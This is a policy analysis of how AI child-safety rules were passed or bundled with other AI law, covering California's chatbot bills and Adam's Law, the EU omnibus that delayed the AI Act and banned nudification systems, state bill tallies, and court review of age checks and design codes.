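California's voters can pass laws directly, and the governor cannot veto what they pass. After the veto, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on children and AI, and OpenAI proposed a competing one. When two conflicting measures both pass, the one with more votes prevails. A company can therefore block a strict measure that voters approve by proposing a milder one that gets more votes, though it is only an inference that OpenAI intended this.

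OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals on 9 January 2026. The joint measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, banned advertising targeted at children, and prohibited chatbots from fostering emotional dependency in children or simulating romance with them, according to Common Sense Media (2026). The alliance was unexpected because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed Common Sense Media's earlier bill, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* noted.

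The ballot measure also divided the children's coalition again. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that Tech Oversight California and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy thought the measure would shield companies from accountability. The advocacy group Children Now complained of loopholes and weak enforcement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) reports that by the start of July the sponsors had halted the effort and legislators were using its framework as the starting point for two bills.

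The ballot measure may still have helped those bills. In April the California Chamber of Commerce opposed Padilla's new bill unless he amended it, but called it "an important step in the right direction" and preferred legislation to a ballot measure (*SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, 2026). Legislators can usually amend an ordinary law themselves, but changing a voter-approved law often requires another public vote. Once a ballot measure seemed possible, companies could no longer assume that defeating a bill would leave them with no new rules.

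### Adam's Law

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks combined their efforts in SB 1119, which they named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. SB 1119 became the main bill, although Padilla's other chatbot bill, SB 300, had passed the Senate 38–0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026). SB 1119 passed the Assembly 64–4 and the Senate 39–0, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Sanchez was now a co-author. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026.

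Adam's Law revives much of AB 1064 under a different standard. Companies must take "reasonable measures" to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations with children, simulating romantic interest in them or flattering them excessively. A company that takes such measures can now comply even if its chatbot sometimes fails. After the veto, Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reported that it was unclear what changes would satisfy Newsom. The new standard was probably the most important of them.

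By default, children may chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a chatbot. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Most of these duties begin in July 2027.

Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) that companies must alert parents when they detect a threat of self-harm. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is less demanding. When the threat is imminent, a company can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child to a crisis line. It has to try to notify a parent only after learning that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

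Lawmakers conceded more on enforcement than on chatbots' behaviour. The July version required annual audits and let families seek punitive damages. The final law requires audits every two years, starting by 2029, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue until 2032, and omits punitive damages from the remedies it lists. But they also added the ban on simulated romance, which several children's groups had wanted.

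Some of the concessions came three days before the final vote, when amendments narrowed families' right to sue, according to a Politico report cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. Politico also reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to reach the governor the week before. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly, and there is no evidence that Altman obtained the changes. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI praised the bill for preserving access to educational features.

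The law also seems to create an accidental gap. It deletes SB 243's special rules for minors, but the rules that replace them don't start until 1 July 2027. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, which would leave six months without either set of rules. Unless another law covers that period, companies would not have to remind children to take breaks. SB 243's suicide protocol will still apply.

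### What separation achieved

The four bills that Newsom decided on in 2024 and 2025 followed a clear pattern.

| Subject | Stricter bill | Milder bill |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
| Companion chatbots | AB 1064, vetoed 2025 | SB 243, signed 2025 |

How strict these bills were predicts their fate better than their subject does. Strictness also explains SB 53's success better than its separation from child protection does, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which was separate too. Wiener won Newsom's signature on SB 53 by dropping SB 1047's most demanding duties.

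Keeping the bills separate protected SB 53 from the dispute over chatbots. Newsom signed it two weeks before he decided on AB 1064. If legislators had combined the two, he would have had to accept restrictions he thought might amount to a ban or reject frontier rules he supported. The children's rules would have endangered the combined bill, whereas in Utah, leaders who wanted a children's chatbot bill objected to the frontier rules.

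Keeping the two chatbot bills separate worked out less well for children's groups, because it let Newsom sign only the milder one. Suppose he valued SB 243 at 3 and AB 1064 at −2. He would have signed a bill combining them, with a total value of 1, but because they were separate, he signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. If he had valued AB 1064 at −4, he would have vetoed the combined bill, and SB 243 would have failed too. Groups that thought the amended SB 243 was an "empty gesture", as the pediatricians put it, had little to lose from combining the bills, while Padilla had much more to lose.

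SB 243 probably also made the veto easier to defend, since Newsom could point to protections he had just signed. The case that it caused the veto is weaker. His objection to a possible ban would have applied without SB 243, and in 2024 he vetoed SB 1047 even though he had no milder frontier bill to sign instead.

Only some companies appear to have backed SB 243 to stop AB 1064. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that CCIA and the Chamber of Progress embraced SB 243 as an alternative. The timing supports this, at least for CCIA. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) still listed CCIA as an opponent on 10 September. On 19 September, after both bills had passed the legislature, CCIA (2025) led a request to veto AB 1064, and within days one of its managers was praising SB 243 as the more reasonable approach. By then, anyone who wanted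 the governor to veto AB 1064 could point to SB 243 as a milder bill he could sign instead.

But TechNet still opposed both bills, and the American Innovators Network asked Newsom to veto them. Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025) reported similar requests. Start-ups had particular reason to fear SB 243 because they would struggle to handle the lawsuits it allowed. The industry therefore had no single plan to trade one bill for the other, although some of its largest trade groups probably did see SB 243 as part of such a trade.

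In 2026 TechNet cited the milder law, SB 243, in arguing against SB 1119. It told legislators that companies were still putting SB 243 into practice, that nobody yet knew whether it worked, and that the new bill would duplicate it. The groups that stopped supporting SB 243 might have feared this argument, but it persuaded no senator to vote against SB 1119. SB 243 also helped the new bill, which reused its definition of a companion chatbot and could be presented as the next step Newsom had promised. The strict rules arrived about a year later than AB 1064's supporters wanted, in a more workable form.

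Legislators also coordinated bills without combining them. SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405, a separate bill on AI auditors, becomes law. Such clauses reduce the uncertainty that leads legislators who trade votes to prefer a single bill, but a governor can still veto one of the bills.

SB 1119 was one of 13 children's online bills that Newsom signed in one day, about as many as the US House combined in its package. *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Jocelyn Wiener, CalMatters, 2026) lists a temporary ban on toys with companion chatbots and a law making social media companies financially liable for failing to protect children. The most disputed bill, AB 1709, bars platforms from offering under-16s features such as infinite scroll. The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked Newsom to veto AB 1709, and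 OpenAI urged him to sign SB 1119, but neither had to take a position on the other twelve bills.

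## The EU ban on nudification apps in a law that delayed other AI rules

California's legislators dealt with children's chatbots and frontier models in separate bills. In the same year, the EU amended the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill meant to delay some of its AI rules, to also ban AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent. Most of the American bundles failed, but the Omnibus became law about eight months after it was first proposed.

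### A bill to delay the AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI in its Article 5. It also places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams. Most of those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies expected to show compliance by following technical standards, but the standards were late, and many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late in being set up.

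The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The proposal postponed the high-risk duties and cut some paperwork, but did not mention sexual images. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 governments vote, both had to approve it. Each first settles its own position, and negotiators then agree on a common text in closed talks called trilogues.

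The table shows the main dates in the final law.

| Rule | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
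| Ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay affected children too. Exam-marking software and some AI safety components in toys are among the systems whose makers got more time.

### How the ban entered the bill

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added an image-editing feature to Grok, its chatbot on X. Within days, people were using it to make realistic sexualised images of real women and girls. The research group AI Forensics estimated that Grok produced at least 6,700 sexual images between 5 and 6 January, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026). xAI restricted the feature, but AI Forensics found that users could get around the restrictions. The scandal also led the UK government to seek new powers over chatbots.

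Spain proposed a ban in January because of Grok, according to the Government of Spain's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026). Stieffatre reported in *France and Spain want to amend AI Act to explicitly ban AI* that by 11 February France had a similar proposal, with an added clause on child sexual abuse material. Cyprus, which was chairing the Council's negotiations, seems to have left both proposals out of its next draft. Spain answered that its proposal "remains in place" and called it a "Red line".

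The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains the governments' replies to that draft. France argued that EU law stopped large platforms from spreading child abuse images but did not stop a company from selling a system designed to make them. It added that criminal law mostly applies after the harm. Ireland supported the ban if legislators drafted it carefully, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing laws.

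Finland did not want to add banned practices, because any complication would push the omnibus closer to August. Belgium agreed with Spain's aim but said it should not hold up the bill. Belgium was also waiting for the Council's lawyers to assess whether the omnibus could include the ban. The final law's preamble seems to address that legal doubt by saying the ban will clarify companies' obligations and so help with "implementation challenges", which the omnibus was officially meant to do.

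Cyprus added the ban at the last minute. *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries' position* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on 10 March that France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia had threatened to block the bill without it. Most Council decisions need the support of at least 15 governments representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Four governments can block a decision if they represent more than 35 per cent, and these four represent over 40 per cent.

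Parliament moved almost at once. A group of 57 members (MEPs) had pressed for a ban, and on 11 March the centre-right and centre-left agreed on a text that included one. That day the Commission confirmed that existing EU law did not prohibit AI systems capable of producing such images. The Grok scandal is a much better explanation for the ban than this admission, which The Next Web treats as the impetus. Spain had made its proposal weeks earlier, and the Council draft already contained the ban.

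### What the ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds two entries to Article 5. The first covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The second covers child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, and has no consent exception.

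| Who | When the ban applies |
|---|---|
| A company offering a system whose purpose is to make such material | Whenever it puts the system on the EU market or into service |
| A company offering a general system, such as Grok | If the system's design makes such material a foreseeable and repeatable result, without significant technical changes, and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards |
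| An organisation using someone else's system | Only if it uses the system in order to make such material |

The second row matters most for Grok, since xAI did not build it as a nudification app. France's February draft covered only systems "designed" to produce the images, so it would probably not have covered Grok. Under the final text, a regulator would ask whether xAI's safeguards matched the state of the art and whether the company fixed reported workarounds. Safeguards can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse and blocking certain outputs. The developer of an open model seems to be in a safer position if someone else must substantially alter the model before it produces such images.

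For images of adults, the ban does not cover cartoons, unidentifiable people, or images that reveal no intimate parts. An app that puts a real woman in a bikini without her consent could therefore remain legal under this rule. The ban also exempts medical uses in some circumstances, and edits to an existing intimate image that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. For child abuse material, the exceptions follow national law and include police investigations and tests of a system's safeguards.

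The AI Act's rules for users do not cover personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home falls under criminal law instead. The company that supplied the app can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its turnover under Article 99 of the Act. The EU ban targets the tools, whereas the US TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with the publication and removal of the images.

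### The votes

Parliament's committees backed the combined text on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted it as a negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records.

The trilogue then stalled over a different subject. Parliament wanted to move AI duties for products such as medical devices, toys and lifts out of the AI Act and into the safety laws for each product. Orgalim, a trade association for European technology manufacturers, had proposed a similar change. Spain's government opposed it as deregulation. On 5 May the Commission was still looking for wording on the transfer, according to Agence Europe's *AI omnibus European Commission confident of agreement*. Two days later the negotiators agreed to move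 only the duties for machinery.

That outcome disappointed many of the MEPs who most wanted lighter rules. On 16 June Parliament approved the final law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The table breaks down the vote by party group, using data from HowTheyVote's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
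| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (right-wing) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| No group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

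Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the ECR, said his group would abstain because the law simplified too little. The Patriots tried to have Parliament reject the deal and lost by 468 votes to 135. Pisonero Hernández reports both in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

The ban was in the text in both March and June, yet the number of MEPs voting for the bill fell by 146. The ban was evidently not enough to keep the support of the right-wing groups once the trilogue had reduced the deregulation they wanted. It also failed to keep the support of most French MEPs, even though France's government had helped to put it in the bill. Of the 73 French MEPs who took part in the final vote, only 7 voted for the law and 57 abstained.

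The two lead negotiators presented the law differently in *AI Act*, a European Parliament press release on the final vote. Arba Kokalari, of the European People's Party, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" and mentioned the child abuse ban last. Michael McNamara, of Renew, stressed that Parliament had kept the Act's structure and "fought for the ban".

### Whether the ban won votes for the delay

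The Greens are the best evidence that bundling the ban with the delay affected the vote. In the June debate, they and the Left said that the AI Act had not needed reopening and that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", but both welcomed the ban. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green negotiator, was glad to have turned "this attempt at weakening AI rules into a Green win", according to Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban* (2026). About three-quarters of the Greens who took part in the vote then backed the law, although they had opposed its main purpose.

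The ban may not have been the Greens' only reason for supporting the law. Van Sparrentak also said that the Greens had kept the deregulation "to a minimum" and that industry now had clarity. The Left had much the same complaint as the Greens and also liked the ban, but three-quarters of its members voted against the law.

The law would have passed without support from the Greens and the Left. If all 43 of its supporters in those groups and everyone who abstained had voted against it, it would still have passed by 380 votes to 274. Because the Greens could not have stopped the delay, they lost little by supporting the law and could share the credit for the ban.

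If the 114 Socialists who supported the law had also switched, it would have had only 266 votes, and the right-wing groups that abstained could have defeated it. The March deal between the centre-right and centre-left included the ban, which may have helped secure Socialist support. McNamara came close to implying this in the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, when he welcomed a compromise acceptable to "at least the centrist parties" and then noted that it included the ban. But he did not say that the Socialists would have refused a deal without it, and the same compromise settled other disputes.

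The European People's Party and the three groups to its right could also have formed a majority, with 342 of the 654 MEPs who voted in June. Those three groups wanted more simplification, so a delay without the ban might have passed with their help if the party had been willing to rely on them and the governments had accepted the result.

Adding the ban removed a threat to the delay in the Council, but that threat existed only because four governments wanted the ban. At least two of them also had reasons to want the omnibus. France had asked for less paperwork than the Council's draft required, and Germany wanted to spare companies overlapping rules. Cyprus gave way first, so it is unknown whether the governments would have let the August deadline pass.

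The deadline is the strongest reason to think the delay would have passed anyway. Without a new law, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August, before the standards were finished. Denmark and Ireland already supported fixed new dates in February. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026) described adoption before August as a priority. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, and the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. It took effect three days after publication instead of the usual twenty.

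It is unclear whether the delay could have passed without the ban. It probably could have in Parliament, unless the Socialists had made the ban a condition, and the four governments' threat in the Council was never tested. There is better evidence that the delay helped the ban. The approaching deadline had made the omnibus close to a must-pass bill, and Spain and its allies attached a popular measure to it. In Congress, by contrast, the White House had hoped that popular children's bills would help pass its unpopular limits on state AI law.

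A separate ban might well have passed too, since Finland and Belgium had objected to the timing, not the aim. But it would normally have needed a new Commission proposal and separate negotiations in Parliament and the Council. The Commission's review of which AI practices to prohibit had missed a deadline in August 2025 and was still unfinished in March 2026. By using the omnibus, Spain got its ban into law about six months after proposing it.

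## How child-only AI bills fare against broad ones in legislatures and courts

Spain attached its ban to a larger bill, but US state legislators have more often put chatbot rules in separate bills. They have introduced enough of these since 2025 to tally, though the tallies group bills by technology and seldom list child-only bills separately.

### What the state counts include

The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, tracked 210 AI bills in 42 states in 2025. The count covers bills likely to affect companies that develop or use AI, and leaves out changes to criminal law and bills that mention AI only in passing. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) reports that 20 of the 210, about 9 per cent, were "enacted", which means that both chambers had passed them, even if the governor had yet to act. California's governor later vetoed at least three of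 the 20, so at most 17 became law. The vetoed bills include SB 7, on employers' use of automated decisions, and two that Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists.

Five of the 20 dealt with chatbots. One, California's AB 1064, applied only to children, and Newsom vetoed it. The other four, from California, Maine, New York and Utah, also protected adults.

A success rate for chatbot bills in 2025 based on Gluck and colleagues' figures would be unreliable, because some bills probably appear in several categories. Their chart puts chatbot bills at 3.8 per cent of the 210 bills, or about eight, but it puts one category at 0.4 per cent, which would be less than one bill.

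About two dozen of the 210 bills proposed broad rules for "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. No state enacted a new framework of this kind in 2025, although a few amended existing laws.

The Future of Privacy Forum keeps a separate list of 2026 bills that explicitly cover chatbots. In August, its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* listed 98 bills in 34 states (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). It also listed 16 enacted laws, 11 from 2026 and five from 2025. By November, the tracker had grown to 126 bills in 37 states (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026). In the meantime, California had enacted Adam's Law and a temporary ban on chatbot toys, and New York had banned a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for minors, which brought the 2026 total to at least 14 laws.

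In a separate count from New York University, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots or similar systems by 1 July, out of more than 100 bills. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* has the widest count, covering anything related to AI, even bills that impose no requirements on companies.

| Count | Bills introduced | Enacted | Rate |
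|---|---|---|---|
| All AI-related bills, 2025 (MultiState) | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| AI bills affecting industry, 2025 (Gluck and colleagues) | 210 | At most 17 | At most 8% |
| New high-risk frameworks, 2025 (Gluck and colleagues) | About 24 | 0 | 0% |
| Companion chatbot bills, to 1 July 2026 (Brennen) | Over 100 | 14 | Under 14% |
| Chatbot bills, to November 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum) | 126 | At least 14 | At least 11% |

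Chatbot bills in 2026 passed at about the same rate as AI bills of all kinds did in 2025. The failure of the broad frameworks stands out. There is no comparable rate for broad bills in 2026, because Brennen describes the "near total collapse" of general laws against algorithmic discrimination but doesn't count the bills, and Steptoe covers selected bills in only five states.

Sorting bills by subject also hides some bundling. New York's 2025 chatbot rules were part of a bill that also required companies to disclose when an algorithm sets a personalised price, and the state passed more chatbot rules in its 2026 budget. Both sets of rules count as chatbot laws, although neither passed as a stand-alone bill.

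### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

In 2025 Congress passed a narrow AI measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, almost unanimously. The Senate approved it without a recorded vote, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* tracked AI measures affecting private companies from 2023 to 2025 and lists the act as the only federal law among them.

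The act protects adults as well as children, so it is evidence about narrow bills more than child-only ones. Its requirements for platforms are also fairly light. They can wait for a complaint before acting, and they don't have to redesign their products or check users' ages. KOSA covers only minors and won 91 Senate votes, but its duty of care extends to product design, and it still isn't law. That comparison suggests that a bill's requirements matter at least as much as whom it protects.

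### Colorado, Virginia and Connecticut

Colorado enacted the first broad state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It gave developers and the businesses using their systems a duty of care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and required those businesses to assess the systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to rework it. They could not agree on changes, and in a 2025 special session they only postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026.

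Colorado's original AI law never took effect. Opponents challenged it in federal court, the Justice Department joined them, and a court paused enforcement. On 14 May 2026, Governor Polis signed SB 189, which repealed and replaced the law. According to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, the new version relies on notices and disclosures and drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It takes effect in January 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Even so, according to Lau and colleagues, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement in July suggesting that complying with Colorado's AI anti-discrimination law might expose a company to federal liability.

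Colorado's legislature also passed a chatbot bill in the same session (LexBlog, 2026), and Polis signed it. This is a better comparison than the national totals because both bills faced the same legislators, governor and pressure from Washington. But they differed in much besides breadth, since the broad law would have changed how employers, lenders and landlords make decisions.

In 2025, Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, a broad bill on high-risk AI systems, but Republican Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Democrats won the governorship that November and already controlled both chambers, so they could have passed the bill again. Instead they enacted HB 797, which orders a study of whether independent organisations could check AI systems against agreed standards. The federal threats over broadband money may have deterred them from reviving the broad bill.

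Connecticut did enact a bundle. Its high-risk AI bill had failed in two earlier sessions, although in 2025 the Senate passed a version cut down mainly to transparency rules. In 2026 the state adopted SB 5, which combines chatbot and youth-safety rules with a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test products under relaxed rules, and a measure on frontier developers. Engine describes that measure as regulating the developers, but Brennen explains that it only protects employees who report dangers and doesn't require safety plans or audits. Utah's failed HB 286 would have required much more. Connecticut shows that a state can pass children's rules and wider AI rules together, at least when the wider rules are light and Democrats are in control. It is unclear whether the children's rules won any votes for the rest.

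### Why the rates do not prove that narrow bills do better

Child-only bills and broad bills usually differ in how heavy the duties they impose are. Suppose that legislatures pass 15 per cent of bills with light duties and 5 per cent of bills with heavy ones, whatever their subject. If 80 of 100 children's bills are light, 13 will pass. If only 20 of 100 broad bills are light, 7 will pass. The children's bills pass almost twice as often, even though subject has no effect on passage in this example.

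Real bills give this explanation some support. AB 1064, which was narrow but strict, was vetoed. Arizona's governor vetoed a chatbot bill in 2026, Illinois legislators let another die, and Utah's Senate rejected one. Texas enacted a broad AI law in 2025 that gives companies a defence if they fix violations and follow a recognised risk-management framework. Tennessee may be an exception. Engine reports that the state made it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support, which is narrow but strict. However, neither the Forum's August list nor *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) includes Tennessee, so the trackers differ on what counts as a chatbot law.

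Children's bills also drew more public attention. Several families had sued chatbot companies over teenagers' deaths, and legislators could point to a particular product and child. By contrast, people harmed by a biased hiring system may never learn that it rejected them.

The opposition also varied in strength. CCIA (2026), the trade association that fought AB 1064, now calls for "targeted, practical safeguards" in place of broad state laws. But it also challenged Texas's age checks for app stores in court, so its opposition to a law seems to depend more on what compliance would involve than on how narrow the law's subject is.

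Finally, legislators chose their subjects with federal policy in mind. In his December 2025 order, the president promised not to seek preemption of state child safety laws, and Brennen thinks this may have softened the order's chilling effect on such legislation. Eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control enacted chatbot laws in the first half of 2026. A year earlier, only California and New York had passed companion chatbot laws. Most of the new laws built on those two, so their sponsors could copy tested text, an advantage that sponsors of a new framework lacked.

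### First Amendment review and age checks

The rules that make children's bills popular can be hard to defend in court, because many of them limit what people may read, say or see. Under the First Amendment, a court usually applies strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The state must then show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, a test few laws survive. Many laws survive intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

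In June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law on pornography sites by 6 votes to 3 in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, applying intermediate scrutiny. The law requires commercial sites to check users' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that a state may keep such material from children and that checking adults' ages only incidentally burdens their right to see it. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law had to meet strict scrutiny because it burdened adults' access to lawful speech based on the content of that speech.

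The majority's reasoning in *Paxton* depends on the kind of material involved. Children have no constitutional right to pornography, but they do have a right to read most of what appears on social media or comes from a chatbot. A state that wants age checks for those services can cite *Paxton* to show that such checks are not always unconstitutional, though a court may not apply the same lenient test.

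Texas has already enacted its own App Store Accountability Act, SB 2420. It imposes the same kind of age checks and parental consent as the federal bill of that name, and it covers news and Bible apps as well as social media. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked the law on First Amendment grounds, likening it to a rule that bookshops check every customer's age at the door. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, then suspended that order.

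In July 2026 the Supreme Court refused a request from CCIA and a student group to restore the block on Texas's app store law. Lau and colleagues point out that the order was procedural. Texas can enforce the law while the lower courts decide whether it is constitutional. The refusal is therefore weak evidence about the final outcome, but app stores must build the checks now. Other states and the sponsors of the federal app store bill can also cite the Texas law as a working example.

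### California's Design Code

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022, but the law has spent years in court. Under the act, online services that children are likely to use must either estimate users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children, and they must set privacy controls high by default. NetChoice, the technology trade group, sued before the law took effect, and a federal judge has twice blocked it.

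On 12 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on the case for the second time. Its decision in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026) upheld part of the block and lifted the rest. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a provision in all its uses instead of a particular one. To win such a challenge on free-speech grounds, a challenger has to show that the provision's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. According to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), NetChoice did not meet this standard for the age-estimation rule or for the definition of which services the act covers.

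NetChoice did better against the limits on using children's data and the ban on "dark patterns", designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. The judges found these clauses too vague for companies to tell what they prohibited. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned that the same terms appear in other states' design codes.

New York's new chatbot law may face a similar objection. It forbids a chatbot to flatter minors or suggest that it has emotions. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who said that some of the categories are undefined and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A legislature can reduce this risk by listing specific conduct, but companies may then find designs the list doesn't cover.

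Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, sees the court's recent decisions as largely a defeat for NetChoice. Johnson advises Common Sense Media and filed a brief defending the code. That view describes the rulings better than their practical effect, since the law had given children little protection nearly four years after it passed. The case has gone back to the trial judge, and Holland & Knight noted that California had agreed to pause enforcement the last time NetChoice renewed its challenge.

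Most chatbot laws have hardly been tested in court. Of the 12 states that Tobey and colleagues list, nine have laws that take effect only in 2027, so the survival rate of chatbot laws is unknown. Broad AI laws can also face lawsuits, as Colorado's did.

### When a struck clause takes others with it

If a court strikes down one clause of a law, it must decide whether the rest can stand, a question called severability. In the Design Code case, the trial judge blocked the valid parts along with the invalid ones. MLex's *Most of California’s age-appropriate design law can go forward* (2026) reported that the appeals court lifted the block on the valid parts because it was too early in the case to decide severability.

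When a clause is invalid, California courts decide whether to keep the rest of the law by asking whether it is still grammatical without the clause, whether it can still work, and whether the legislature would have passed it knowing that the clause would be struck down. Other states use similar tests. Federal courts generally keep the provisions that can still function, unless Congress clearly would not have wanted them without the invalid clause.

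The third question matters most for bundling. Suppose 45 of 100 legislators want frontier safety rules, and another 10 vote for them only because the bill also contains a children's clause. The bill passes with 55 votes. If a court later strikes down the children's clause, opponents can argue that the frontier rules would have had only 45 votes without it and should be struck down too. Evidence that the clause won those extra votes strengthens their argument. But judges rarely count votes this way, and a severability clause, which declares that the parts of a law should stand separately, usually helps keep the rest in force.

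The table applies these tests to several designs.

| Design of the law | What a court strikes | Likely effect on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sections for children's chatbots and frontier models, as in Utah's HB 286 | The children's section | The frontier section can work alone and probably survives |
| Special duties for users whom a mandatory age check identifies as minors | The age check | Those duties probably fall, unless companies can identify minors another way |
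| Age checks, or the same protections for everyone, as in California's Design Code | The age checks | The default protections can still work |
| One definition of "harm to minors" used throughout the law | The definition, as too vague | Every duty that relies on it is at risk |

The White House's proposal to trade KOSA for limits on state law carried the opposite risk. A court could strike down KOSA's duty of care for restricting speech but leave the preemption clause in force, because that clause does not regulate speech. States would then lose their own children's laws without gaining the federal protection meant to replace them.

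Congress could prevent this with an inseverability clause, under which the limits on state law would lapse if a court struck down the duty of care. The clause would also give companies that want to keep those limits less reason to sue over the duty of care, because winning would bring the state laws back.

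## Public opinion and the arguments over pairing

Sponsors who add child safety rules to a wider AI bill usually assume that those rules are the popular part. Polls only partly support this, because most Americans also want more regulation of AI in general. Opinion on preemption depends heavily on how pollsters word the question.

### Polls on children, regulation and preemption

The most neutral figures are in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), whose survey used balanced questions and a panel meant to represent all US adults. Much of the polling on preemption comes from its opponents. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3-to-1* covers a November 2025 poll about adding preemption to the annual defence bill. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes a later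 survey by the same institute, which focused on five Republican states and Michigan as well as a national sample.

| Poll | Sample | Question | Result | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much | Too little: Democrats 80%, Republicans 58% |
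| Same poll | 1,320 adults | How will AI affect children's safety online over ten years? | 61% negatively, 11% positively | Negatively: Democrats 66%, Republicans 57% |
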